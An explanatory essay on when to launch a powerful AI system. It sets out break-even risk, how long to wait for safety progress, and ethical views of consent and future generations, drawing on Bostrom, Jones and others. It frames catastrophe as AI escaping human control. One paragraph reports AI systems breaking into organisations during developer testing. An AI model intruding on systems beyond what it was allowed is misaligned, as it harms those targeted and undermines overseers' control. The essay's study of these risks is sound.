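# Deciding when to launch a powerful AI system: acting now, waiting for a safer design, or waiting for a better risk estimate

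## What does the decision to launch involve?

A company or government that has built a very powerful AI system, or is close to building one, has to decide whether to launch it now, wait, or never launch it. The system might cure diseases and help prevent wars and pandemics. It might also escape human control and do irreversible harm. Several philosophers and economists have begun to model this decision as a problem of timing.

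Launching a system here means putting it into use at a scale that may be impossible to reverse. The catastrophe probability is the chance that a launch at a given time leads to an irreversible disaster, such as human extinction or permanent loss of control over the AI. People usually learn to handle a new technology by trial and error, but the philosopher Toby Ord told Andy Fitch in an interview about his book *The Precipice* that a disaster of this kind leaves no chance to try again.

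Developers already face milder versions of this choice. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called the six-week delay a proactive step, not a response to a particular danger. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his condition for waiting longer: "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January." Six days before the announcement, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that some employees consider certain models too powerful ever to release.

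### Expected value

People usually compare the options by expected value. For a bad event, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the expectation value as the event's probability multiplied by some measure of its severity, commonly the number of deaths. An option's expected value is the sum of these products over its possible outcomes, with good outcomes counted as positive and bad ones as negative.

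In a simple example, the world gains 100 units of value if a launch goes well and loses 400 if it ends in catastrophe, while never launching is worth zero. At a catastrophe probability of 10 percent, launching has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50, which is better than never launching. At 30 percent, the expected value is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −50, which is worse. The break-even risk is the catastrophe probability at which launching now and never launching have equal expected value, which is 20 percent in this example.

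The numbers are arbitrary, and most of the disagreement is about which numbers should replace them. The size of the loss depends on whether we count only people now alive or also all the generations that might follow. Assigning zero to never launching also assumes something about how the world would fare without the system.

### What waiting can buy

Waiting can produce a safer system, because further work lowers the catastrophe probability. It can also produce a better estimate, because tests and study show more accurately what that probability is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, draws the same line between work that changes an AI system and work that gives information about it. (Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field.)

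Suppose that a year of work reduces the catastrophe probability in the example from 10 percent to 5 percent. The expected value of launching rises from 50 to 75, before subtracting any losses from spending the year. The owner would get this gain even without running any tests or learning anything during the year.

A better risk estimate is useful only if it can change the decision. Suppose the owner's 10 percent estimate is the average of two figures the owner considers equally likely, 5 and 15 percent, and a test would show which is true. Both are below the break-even risk of 20 percent, so the owner would launch whatever the result. If the only choices are launching now and never launching, the test has no value. Now suppose the owner sees a 90 percent chance that the risk is 5 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 55 percent. The average is still 10 percent, but a test that showed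 the risk to be 55 percent would stop the owner from launching. The test would not change how dangerous the system is. Value-of-information calculations estimate the value of such a test by comparing a decision made after the evidence with one made before it.

For most of his paper, Bostrom combines both benefits of waiting, a safer design and a better risk estimate, into a single rate of safety progress, the fraction of the remaining catastrophe probability that a year of further work removes. When he separates them, the best plan is a policy of launching if the test results are good enough and continuing work if they are not, rather than a fixed launch date. He adds that testing has value only if the people in charge are willing and able to change their plans in response to the results. Amodei's condition about January has roughly this form, although "not satisfied" does not specify which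 findings would lead to a longer delay.

In practice, the same months of work tend to produce both a somewhat safer system and a somewhat better risk estimate. Anthropic is using its six weeks to move technical staff onto safety, security and alignment (getting an AI system to behave in line with human values and intentions), which should make the system safer. The outside evaluators it already works with can supply better risk estimates. It is hard to say how much six weeks will improve either one. The economist Li Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes.

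### What waiting costs

Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die each day of disease, ageing and other causes, so about 7 million would die during a six-week delay. That figure is an upper limit on the lives lost to ordinary mortality through the delay, because only deaths that a successful launch would eventually have prevented count, and Bostrom has in mind a superintelligence, not Anthropic's next model. A lag between launch and cures would not reduce the loss. If new treatments needed ten years of trials after a launch, a six-week delay would still postpone them by six weeks, and six weeks' worth of patients would miss them. Illness and suffering short of death add up in the same way.

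Other dangers also continue while the system stays off. Ord told Fitch that nuclear weapons were the first human-made danger to exceed the background level of natural ones, that climate change brought another, and that he expects engineered pandemics to join them over the coming century. Bostrom expects the danger from sources other than AI to grow as other technologies advance. He thinks a well-behaved superintelligence could help contain it, for instance by countering new bioweapons or helping states avoid war, so waiting to launch would delay that help.

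The decision also depends on rivals. Gan cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country in AI is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader's progress at the frontier stopped. On those figures, if the leader waited much more than a year, the rival might launch a system instead. Amodei gives a similar reason for slowing down without stopping. "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first," he wrote, as quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. He also cited the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely, and said that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that.

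A developer also has private costs. Eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in getting models out. A company will naturally count the revenue it loses by waiting, but that loss should weigh much less in a calculation for the whole world, since some of its customers will go to another developer.

### State risk, transition risk and hazard rates

Delay affects the danger of nuclear war and the danger of the launch differently. Nuclear war is a state risk, meaning that the danger accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. The launch is a transition risk, which some authors call a step risk, because the danger comes once, with the move to a new condition. According to *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction in his book *Superintelligence*. Asteroids are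 the standard example of a state risk. Unless somebody learns to deflect them, a large one is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Time alone does not change a transition risk, so delay lowers it only if somebody uses the time to prepare.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, Stephen McAleese (2022) uses rough numbers to compare the risk that delay removes with the risk it adds. He takes from Ord a chance of about 1 in 10,000 per century that natural events of all kinds, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, cause an existential catastrophe, or 0.0001 percent per year. McAleese guesses that a year of alignment research lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by about one percentage point, though he calls this very uncertain. If nature were the only other danger, a year's delay would remove ten thousand times as much risk as it added. Even if his guess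 were a hundred times too high, natural disasters would give humanity no reason to hurry. Human-made dangers might give one, and McAleese names synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology. He concludes that delay tends to lower total risk only where the risk from AI is high relative to the other risks combined.

AI carries both transition risk and state risk, however. In Gan's model, the transition risk comes from moving to a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, and the state risk comes from each month that a system of a given capability is in operation. Slower progress spreads the same advance over more months, so it increases the state risk and leaves the transition risk unchanged, unless safety research improves in the meantime. A complete pause halts the transition risk while it lasts, but the systems already running remain dangerous.

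Because state risks build up over time, the models represent them as hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a bad event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan's example is a catastrophe with a hazard rate of 0.01 a month. Over a year the cumulative hazard is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability that the catastrophe happens within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The probability is below 12 percent because the hazard in later months applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened. This difference is minor when the cumulative hazard is small, but over ten years at the same rate the cumulative hazard reaches 1.2, while the probability of catastrophe is about 70 percent.

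The case for waiting also depends on whether the hazard rate measures the risk to individuals or to humanity as a whole. Bostrom uses the yearly chance that an individual dies, which he sets at 1 in 40 by assuming that people now alive have 40 years left on average. McAleese's comparison uses the natural risk to humanity as a whole, which is about one in a million a year. Waiting a year therefore looks much riskier by Bostrom's measure than by McAleese's, under which natural disasters add almost no risk.

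### One actor, one launch date

The simplest timing models assume that one actor picks one launch date. Bostrom concedes that superintelligence may arrive through a long series of advances, deployments and gradual integration into the economy, with no particular moment of launch. He uses a single launch because it makes the structure of the problem easier to see, and he expects his points to apply to more complicated cases.

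Events in 2026 cast some doubt on that expectation. Anthropic kept releasing models, including updates to its top-end Mythos and Fable lines, in the months before its pause, so it was choosing the next steps in a series of releases. Systems also did harm before release or independently of it. KTVU lists several cases from developers' own testing. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, and Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test of its hacking skills. These break-ins were far smaller than the disasters in the decision models. But a calculation that assumes all of a system's danger begins at launch omits them, and it makes waiting look safer than it is if the system is running in a laboratory in the meantime.

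The lone decision-maker is also an idealisation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a social planner who maximises everyone's welfare and faces no competitive pressure as a benchmark for competing developers' choices, but no such planner exists. Bostrom writes that nobody has full control over the timing, and partly for that reason he declines to draw policy recommendations from his models alone.

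### Surgery or Russian roulette

Two comparisons recur in arguments about launching, and they give opposite accounts of what happens if nobody does.

In February 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, as saying that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". The gun is the only danger in Russian roulette, so a player who puts it down is safe. Russell also objects that the companies choose to take a risk that everyone else shares without having agreed to it.

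Bostrom rejects that comparison and instead compares the decision to that of a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The operation could kill the patient. Without it, the patient can expect to live a few more months, with a daily risk of death that starts small and keeps rising. If it succeeds, the patient gains many years of better health. Waiting might bring a more skilful surgeon, which represents progress in safety, but the disease would get worse in the meantime. The patient stands for the people alive today, all of whom will otherwise die of something, and Bostrom argues on this basis that even a high probability of catastrophe can be worth accepting. He leaves the interests of possible future generations for other work. In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he also recommends "not fixating too much on all the specific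 numbers".

In the two-outcome example, never launching is worth zero if launching is like roulette and less than zero if it is like surgery, because a patient who refuses the operation is still dying. If never launching is worth −50 instead of zero, the break-even risk rises from 20 percent to 30 percent.

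## How much risk could a launch be worth, and for whom?

If the only alternative to launching now is never launching, the break-even risk depends on three values: that of a successful launch (S), of no launch at all (N) and of a catastrophe (C). At a catastrophe probability of p, launching has an expected value of (1 − p) × S + p × C. Setting this equal to N and solving for p gives the break-even risk:

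p = (S − N) / (S − C)

The numerator is how much better a successful launch would make the world than it would otherwise have been. The denominator is the difference in value between success and catastrophe. In the earlier two-outcome example, where S = 100, C = −400 and N = 0, the ratio is 100/500, or 20 percent.

Most published calculations assume that a catastrophe kills everyone, and they assign death a value of zero. The break-even risk then simplifies to 1 − N/S, which depends only on how many times better the world would be with the system than without it. If the world would be twice as good, the break-even risk is 50 percent, and if it would be ten times as good, 90 percent. Philosophers and economists using this formula have reached figures from about 0.001 percent to more than 95 percent because they disagree about the values of N and S.

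### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom measures both values in remaining years of life. Without superintelligence, he estimates that people have an average of 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at about 0.07 percent a year, the rate for a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. At a constant death rate, average remaining life is one divided by that rate, or about 1,400 years. If x is the risk that the launch fails and failure kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97 percent.

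Bostrom considers this estimate conservative. Most deaths at that age have external causes such as accidents, and a superintelligence might prevent many of those too. Doubling the estimate from 1,400 to 2,800 years would raise the break-even risk only from 97.1 to 98.6 percent. Even a much smaller gain can justify a large risk. If success added 20 years, so that people had 60 years left instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

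His general formula also allows for a change in the quality of life. Launching is better than never launching if

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Here m0 is the yearly hazard of death without the system, and m1 is the hazard after a successful launch. The weights q0 and q1 represent the quality of a year of life before and after launch. Dividing q by m gives the expected number of quality-adjusted years, so the fraction is N/S again. With m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1,400 and equal quality, the break-even risk is 97 percent. If life after launch were also twice as good, the break-even risk in the 60-year case would rise from 33 to 67 percent. For a launch that doubled the quality of life without lengthening it, the break-even risk would be 50 percent.

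The formula gives a year of life a thousand years from now the same weight as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and in his later models Bostrom accounts for this with a discount rate, 3 percent a year in the middle case. Applying that rate to the choice between launching now and never launching adds 0.03 to both hazards. The break-even risk falls to 1 − 0.0307/0.055, or about 44 percent, less than half the headline figure.

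People may also value each extra year less the more years they already have. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip in which heads doubles their remaining life and tails kills them at once, although the expected number of years is the same either way. He borrows a measure of this reluctance from health economics, under which a person would accept the flip only if heads multiplied their remaining life by about two and a half. This lowers the 97 percent figure only to about 93 percent, because a 35-fold gain is still enormous after a moderate downward adjustment.

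All these figures refer to the probability that everyone dies. Because a misaligned system might not kill everyone, Bostrom thinks the tolerable probability of launching one could be higher still, plausibly as high as 100 percent on his assumptions. In the formula with S, N and C, survivors make C greater than zero, which raises the break-even risk. But a permanent loss of control could leave people alive in conditions worse than death. If a catastrophe were as bad as a success is good, C would be −1,400 and the break-even risk would be 1,360/2,800, or 49 percent.

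### What enormous wealth is worth

A powerful AI system might make people much richer as well as healthier. Economists usually assume that extra consumption benefits a person less the more they already consume, and the break-even risk depends heavily on how quickly that benefit shrinks.

Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford, starts *The A.I. Dilemma* with a system that raises consumption by 10 percent for each year it runs and has a 1 percent chance each year of ending the world. He says he made up the risk figure to show the trade-off. Running the system for another year is worthwhile if the growth rate g exceeds δ × v, where δ is the yearly risk of extinction and v is the value of a year of life, expressed in years of consumption. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and each American consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about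 6. At 10 percent growth and 1 percent risk, the system should run until v reaches 10.

Jones's parameter γ (gamma) sets how sharply the benefit of extra consumption falls off. At γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The value of a year of life then rises slowly, and v reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, by which time the total risk of extinction is 33 percent. At γ = 2, a 57 percent rise in consumption brings v to 10, so the system should run for only four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, nobody should switch the system on under either assumption, because the risk times the starting value of v, 2 × 6, is already more than 10.

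In his second model, which is closer to a launch, the whole risk comes at once and survivors enjoy faster growth ever after. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live 100 years on average. Jones calculates the break-even risk as 1 − N/S, with both values measured in well-being summed over time. He considers growth of 10 percent a year and an extreme case in which consumption immediately becomes infinite, each with and without AI also halving the death rate.

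| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite wealth justifies so little risk in the lower rows because well-being has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1. In Jones's calibration for γ = 2, a year at today's American consumption scores 6 and a year of infinite consumption scores 7. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, infinite wealth would justify a risk of 1 − 6/7, or 14 percent. But ordinary growth would also move people toward that ceiling, which cuts the figure to 7 percent.

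This ceiling does not apply to the value of longer life. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy to 200 years, and at γ = 2 it raises the break-even risk from 4.9 to 29 percent. Jones explains that longer life and extinction are "in the same units", since both change how long people can expect to live. With Bostrom's post-launch death rate, γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, the same model gives a break-even risk of about 50 percent. This is lower than Bostrom's 97 percent because Jones gives less weight to the distant future.

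Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, leave longer life out and look only at consumption. (The term p(doom) is informal shorthand for the probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable disaster.) They suppose that AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, with some chance of killing everyone at the start, and they discount the future at 3 percent a year. With logarithmic utility, the break-even risk is 45 percent. It is 0.28 percent when the curvature parameter, their equivalent of Jones's γ, is 1.5, and 0.00115 percent when it is 2. At 0.7 the gains are so large that any risk short of certainty is acceptable. (Their text gives 0.0028 percent for the 1.5 case, but their table and formulas give 0.28.)

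They also calculate how soon a planner would accept extinction if it were certain to come. With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept the end of humanity 42 years after AI took over in exchange for very fast growth until then. With a curvature of 1.5, the planner would insist on at least 196 years before extinction.

At a curvature of 2, Growiec and Prettner's break-even risk is thousands of times lower than Jones's, although they assume faster growth. This is mostly because they set well-being to zero at a minimum subsistence level, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. People would then already have more than 99.99 percent of the well-being that any amount of wealth could give them, so they would have almost nothing left to gain. A year of life would also be worth about 47,000 years of consumption, whereas Jones infers six from American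 data. Even at a curvature of 1.5, it would be worth about 430. Their smallest break-even risks therefore deserve little weight, though Growiec and Prettner agree with Jones that the tolerable risk drops sharply once the curvature is above 1.

Growiec and Prettner report that most empirical estimates put the coefficient of relative risk aversion above 1. Jones also prefers values above 1, because at 1 (logarithmic utility) or below, a society should accept any risk short of certain annihilation in exchange for infinite consumption, a conclusion he finds unappealing. If the coefficient is above 1, a system that made everyone rich without extending anyone's life would be worth a risk of a few percent at most. The very high break-even figures depend on AI also slowing or stopping ageing.

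### Existing people and future generations

Bostrom's 97 percent figure assumes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone decides. An impersonal view also counts the good of people who might never be born. On that view, the loss from extinction is far greater than eight billion lives, because extinction also prevents all later generations from existing.

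*Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom's best-known work on delay, takes the impersonal view and shows that very long delays to technology can be worthwhile in theory if they reduce existential risk. Suppose civilisation could flourish for a billion years if it survives the launch. Raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would then add an expected 10 million years of flourishing, enough to make up for starting 10 million years late. A ten-year delay would lose only one hundred-millionth of the total, so a tiny gain in safety would make up for it.

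The same trade would be absurd on the person-affecting view, since everyone now alive would die in the first century of waiting. The two views also disagree about much smaller risks. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) cites Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10^16 people could live on Earth in the future. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths if only the present population counts, and 10 billion if those future people count too.

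However, an impersonal view does not always lower the break-even risk. Suppose a successful launch gives 1,360 extra years to each of the eight billion people now alive and does nothing for anyone later. The gain is about 1.1 × 10^13 years of life. If extinction would prevent 10^16 future lives of 73 years each, the loss is 7.3 × 10^17 years, and the break-even risk is about 0.0015 percent. But if the system also lengthened every future life from 73 to 1,400 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 73/1,400, or about 95 percent. The break-even risk rises because future people also benefit from the launch, while their number stays the same.

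Jones finds a similar reversal. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, giving the distant future more weight lowers his break-even risk at γ = 2 from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, and it approaches zero as discounting disappears. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the break-even risk from 30 to 91 percent, since every later generation benefits from longer life. Part of this increase comes from a larger population, because people who live longer overlap with more of their descendants. In a simpler example where Jones fixes the number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan is worth up to a 50 percent risk of extinction.

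A launch might also raise humanity's chances of surviving other dangers, and that benefit could be very large on the impersonal view. If humanity had a 60 percent chance of a long future without the system and a 90 percent chance after a successful launch, the break-even risk would be 1 − 60/90, or about 33 percent, even if no individual lived any longer.

These high impersonal figures all hold only if the sole alternative is never launching. If a safer launch is possible later, future generations can still have the longer lives and the protection. Only the people who die during the wait miss out, and on the impersonal view they are a tiny share of everyone who matters. *Astronomical Waste* therefore supports waiting much more strongly than it supports giving up the technology permanently. How long to wait depends on how fast waiting makes the system safer.

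The impersonal view has its own difficulties. Bostrom also gives much larger estimates of the future population, which assume that people settle other galaxies or exist as computer simulations. Häggström points out that with some of those estimates, even a 10^−30 probability of global disaster implies trillions of expected deaths. Crossing a street has at least that chance of setting off such a disaster through some chain of events, so nobody could follow the arithmetic literally. Häggström has some sympathy for counting future generations, but he now considers the argument an impractical detour when AI might kill people who are already alive.

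### Would the same arithmetic justify killing 97 percent of people?

One objection to Bostrom's threshold is that maximising expected years of life could justify a launch that was certain to kill most people. Suppose a launch would kill 97 percent of the world's population, or 7.8 billion people, and give the other 3 percent, or 240 million people, 1,400 years each. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years per person, which is more than the 40 they could expect without the launch.

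In the model, this is equivalent to a 97 percent chance that everyone dies. Bostrom says in a note that his probability of doom could more generally stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies at launch. Jones makes the same assumption but acknowledges that many people would not. They feel that a 10 percent chance of extinction is different from the certain death of 10 percent of people, which he says could justify lower limits on risk.

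Bostrom's model can be defended as an account of what is in each person's interest. If everyone faces the same 97 percent chance of death, each person's life expectancy rises slightly, because survivors would live very long lives. Victims who have already been chosen gain nothing, so their own interests cannot justify killing them. The model therefore doesn't justify massacring known people, but it would justify killing people drawn by lot, because each person's life expectancy would again rise slightly before the draw. Most people would presumably still refuse such a lottery. Giving less weight to very long lives, as Bostrom does in his later models, would not change the result much, since a lottery that killed 92 percent of people would still count as being in each person's interest.

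The objection therefore shows that such a choice cannot depend on expected years of life alone. It does not show which way to adjust for a risk of extinction. On an impersonal view, the lottery is much better than the gamble with everyone's life, since 240 million survivors could rebuild. Growiec and Prettner argue that humanity can survive many separate deaths because individuals can leave children, but nothing offsets a single event that kills everyone. They cite work in evolutionary theory suggesting that people should be more averse to a shared risk than to an equal risk that strikes individuals separately.

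### Preferences and consent

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, makes the most pointed criticism of Bostrom's paper in his essay *Full speed ahead!* He objects first that the paper counts only people now alive, which he finds uncharacteristic of a philosopher famous for counting future generations. He also thinks Bostrom's stated plan to leave the impersonal view for later gives him a kind of deniability, because Bostrom can publish calculations that favour a fast launch and then, when critics object, say that they were never his recommendations. Häggström thinks an author is responsible for which half of an analysis he publishes first, especially if the second half might come too late. That is a fair complaint about priorities, but it does not show an error in the person-affecting calculation.

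Häggström's second objection is to the calculation itself. Bostrom measures what would be good for people by the length and quality of their lives, but people also care about other things, including what happens after they die. Bostrom argues that the effects of concern for others roughly cancel, because grandparents may want to wait for the sake of their grandchildren, while younger people may want to hurry for the sake of their parents. Häggström replies that this covers only people alive today, so the model leaves out his own concern for future generations. Bostrom concedes in a note that some people have such preferences, but he does not include them.

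Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like Bostrom's risks. If people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a life of a thousand years, he expects that most would not answer 95, 20 or even 1 percent, and would think the question mad. He offers no survey to support this. His 2025 paper reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would not halt AI development if the probability of extinction were below 2 percent, because Aaronson thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers. A defender of Bostrom's numbers could say that people are confused about what they really want. Häggström considers that paternalistic, and he does not accept paternalism that exposes everyone to a 95 percent chance of death.

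Even if a launch were in everyone's interest, the people in charge might still need permission. Häggström's 2025 paper opens with a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing the driver, the passenger and two members of the passenger's family. The driver asks the passengers first. Häggström contrasts him with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who has not asked eight billion people whether he may risk their lives. The example is less useful as a guide to how much risk is acceptable, because the jump would save only five minutes. A passenger having a heart attack might accept the same risk to reach hospital sooner, and Bostrom argues that the benefits of superintelligence are also not trivial compared with the lives at stake.

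Medicine's rule of informed consent, which lets a patient refuse an operation, is hard to apply to a launch because if each person on Earth had a veto, somebody would always use it. Häggström notes that the same rule would have blocked most large engineering projects and much of the progress that made people richer. He therefore asks for collective consent. In his 2025 paper, he calls for democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In a later essay, he sets the minimum at a solid majority of the world's population. He also criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

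Requiring majority consent would still leave some people with an objection. A vote to launch would impose the risk of catastrophe on everyone who voted against it, and a vote to wait would deny dying people a treatment they might have chosen. Someone who gives more weight to the first objection can argue that a launch is imposed by a few people on everyone else, while nobody decides to cause disease. That argument relies on a moral distinction between doing harm and allowing it, which a calculation of life expectancy leaves out.

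Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company executives to make the decision, rather than the public or a neutral planner. These people's careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk, and they may feel pushed by competition. Growiec and Prettner suggest that logarithmic or even flatter utility may describe how such people choose. In their calculations, moving from a curvature of 1.5 to logarithmic utility raises the break-even risk from 0.28 percent to 45 percent, so who decides could matter as much as any fact about the system.

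### The old, the sick and the young

Some people have far fewer than the average 40 remaining years, and others have far more. Suppose a successful launch would add 20 years to everyone's life. For someone with 5 years left, the break-even risk is 1 − 5/25, or 80 percent. For someone with 60 years left, it is 1 − 60/80, or 25 percent. At a risk of 50 percent, the first person should want the launch and the second should oppose it. If a successful launch instead gave everyone 1,400 remaining years, their break-even risks would be 99.6 and 95.7 percent, so they would disagree only if the risk was extremely high.

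How much risk a person should accept also depends on wealth. Jones notes that extra consumption does the most good for those who have little, so poor people should be more willing than rich people to gamble on a large rise in living standards. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and more to gain. The old and the sick are also less able to wait for better odds.

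Bostrom combines this with prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone worse off. If the people with most to gain from a launch are also the worst off, their interests should count for more, which favours launching sooner. He argues that this holds for poor countries too, because although their populations are younger, their life expectancy is low enough that people there have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

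The argument depends on whether the badly off are those with few years left, which gives the old extra weight, or those who have lived the fewest years so far, which gives it to the young. Bostrom rejects the second standard. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with the same genetic disease, which will kill each of them at 30. A single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to him that the 10-year-old should have the stronger claim merely for having lived less so far. He finds it more plausible to compare whole lifespans. In rich countries that tends to favour the old, because today's children can expect to benefit from decades of further medical progress. He thinks the result is unclear in poor countries, where many infants die.

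All these weights depend on how people would fare without a launch. A prioritarian could instead base them on how people's lives turn out. A child killed by a failed launch would have one of the shortest lives, and giving extra weight to that outcome would favour caution. Bostrom's prioritarian case for speed leaves this out.

He does consider another view that favours the young, which he calls the "full cup". On this view it is bad to die before about seventy, but living much longer adds little. This limits the value of extra years, much as a ceiling on well-being limits the value of extra consumption in Jones's model. For a 30-year-old who would otherwise live to seventy, a longer life would add nothing of value, so the break-even risk would be zero if the quality of life stayed the same and 50 percent if it doubled. An 80-year-old would have little to lose either way. Bostrom accepts that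 this view would make the best launch date significantly later.

He rejects the view because he thinks it confuses age with the troubles that now come with it, such as illness, loneliness and the loss of friends. If a successful launch restored people to youthful health alongside their families, he sees no reason why life should stop being valuable at seventy. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health, and those still alive a year later would give up even less. The study is good evidence that old people value their remaining time, even in poor health, but it is weaker support for risking that time on a launch, since the patients were reluctant to exchange even a small part of the life they had for a better one.

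## How long is it worth waiting to make the system safer?

The break-even risk is the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching. But a developer can usually also launch later, with a safer system. By Bostrom's figures, people now alive should prefer a launch with a 90 percent probability of catastrophe to no launch at all, but they should prefer to wait if a few years of work would cut that probability to 10 percent. The launch threshold, the risk below which launching now is better than waiting any longer, can therefore be far lower than the break-even risk.

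The basic rule is to keep waiting as long as another year's reduction in risk outweighs what is lost by the delay. Because the rule covers only the next year, it can result in launching too early when safety work is about to speed up, since a year of little progress may lead to much larger gains later. If progress is steady or slowing, the rule gives the right launch date.

### The survival of humanity

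In the simplest model, which Binder published in 2021 and Bostrom calls minimalist, only humanity's long-run survival matters. Until the launch, humanity faces a constant hazard rate r of extinction from other causes. A successful launch permanently removes that danger, while a failed launch causes human extinction. Before the launch, safety work lowers p, the probability that the launch will be catastrophic, at a proportional rate k.

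Another year of work removes about k × p of risk. The wait also adds about r × (1 − p), because a background catastrophe happens with probability r and makes a difference only if the launch would have succeeded. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

k × p > r × (1 − p)

and the two sides are equal when

p = r / (r + k)

which is the launch threshold. If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year and the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, the threshold is 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent. At a catastrophe probability of 50 percent, the next year removes about 5 percentage points of risk and adds 0.05, so the gain is a hundred times the cost. At 1 percent, the year would remove and add about 0.1 points each, and further waiting gains nothing.

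The starting risk does not appear in the threshold. It affects only how long safety work takes to get there.

If safety work stops altogether, k is zero and the threshold rises to 100 percent, so humanity should accept any launch with some chance of success. This is because a constant background risk eventually makes extinction certain. At 0.1 percent a year, humanity has a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting 10,000. This argument fails if people can reduce the background risk without superintelligence, for example through arms control or better vaccines.

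### The life expectancy of people now alive

Bostrom applies the same reasoning to individual lives, keeping his yearly death rates of m0 = 1/40 before the launch and m1 = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The catastrophe probability starts at p0 and falls at the rate k. Someone alive today can then expect to live

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t)) / m0 + e^(−m0 t) × (1 − p0 e^(−kt)) / m1

more years if the launch happens at time t. The part before the plus sign is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The rest is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. Setting the slope of E(t) to zero gives the best launch time:

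t = (1/k) × ln[ p0 (m0 + k) / (m0 − m1) ]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. The corresponding launch threshold is

p = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + k)

which resembles Binder's r / (r + k), with ordinary deaths in place of extinction. The post-launch death rate m1 is subtracted because a successful launch lowers the death rate without ending death.

Suppose the starting risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. If the work proceeds continuously, k is −ln(0.9), or 0.105. The threshold is then 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6 percent, and the risk falls to that level after 9.4 years.

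The marginal rule confirms this, since the gain and loss from another year of delay are equal when the risk is 18.6 percent. Safety work during that year adds about 27.5 years to life expectancy (0.105 × 0.186 × 1,400), and people also live through the year of waiting, which brings the gain to 28.5 years. But people may die before a launch that would have succeeded, which lowers life expectancy by 28.5 years (0.025 × 0.814 × 1,400).

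When the measure is humanity's survival, the same rate of progress and a background risk of 0.1 percent a year give a threshold of 0.9 percent and a wait of 38 years. The table shows the results of each wait on both measures.

| Wait | Catastrophe probability at launch | Remaining life expectancy of people now alive | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 700 years | 50% |
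| 5 years | 29.5% | 875 years | 70% |
| 9.4 years | 18.6% | 910 years | 81% |
| 15 years | 10.3% | 876 years | 88% |
| 38 years | 0.9% | 561 years | 95% |
| 60 years | 0.1% | 343 years | 94% |

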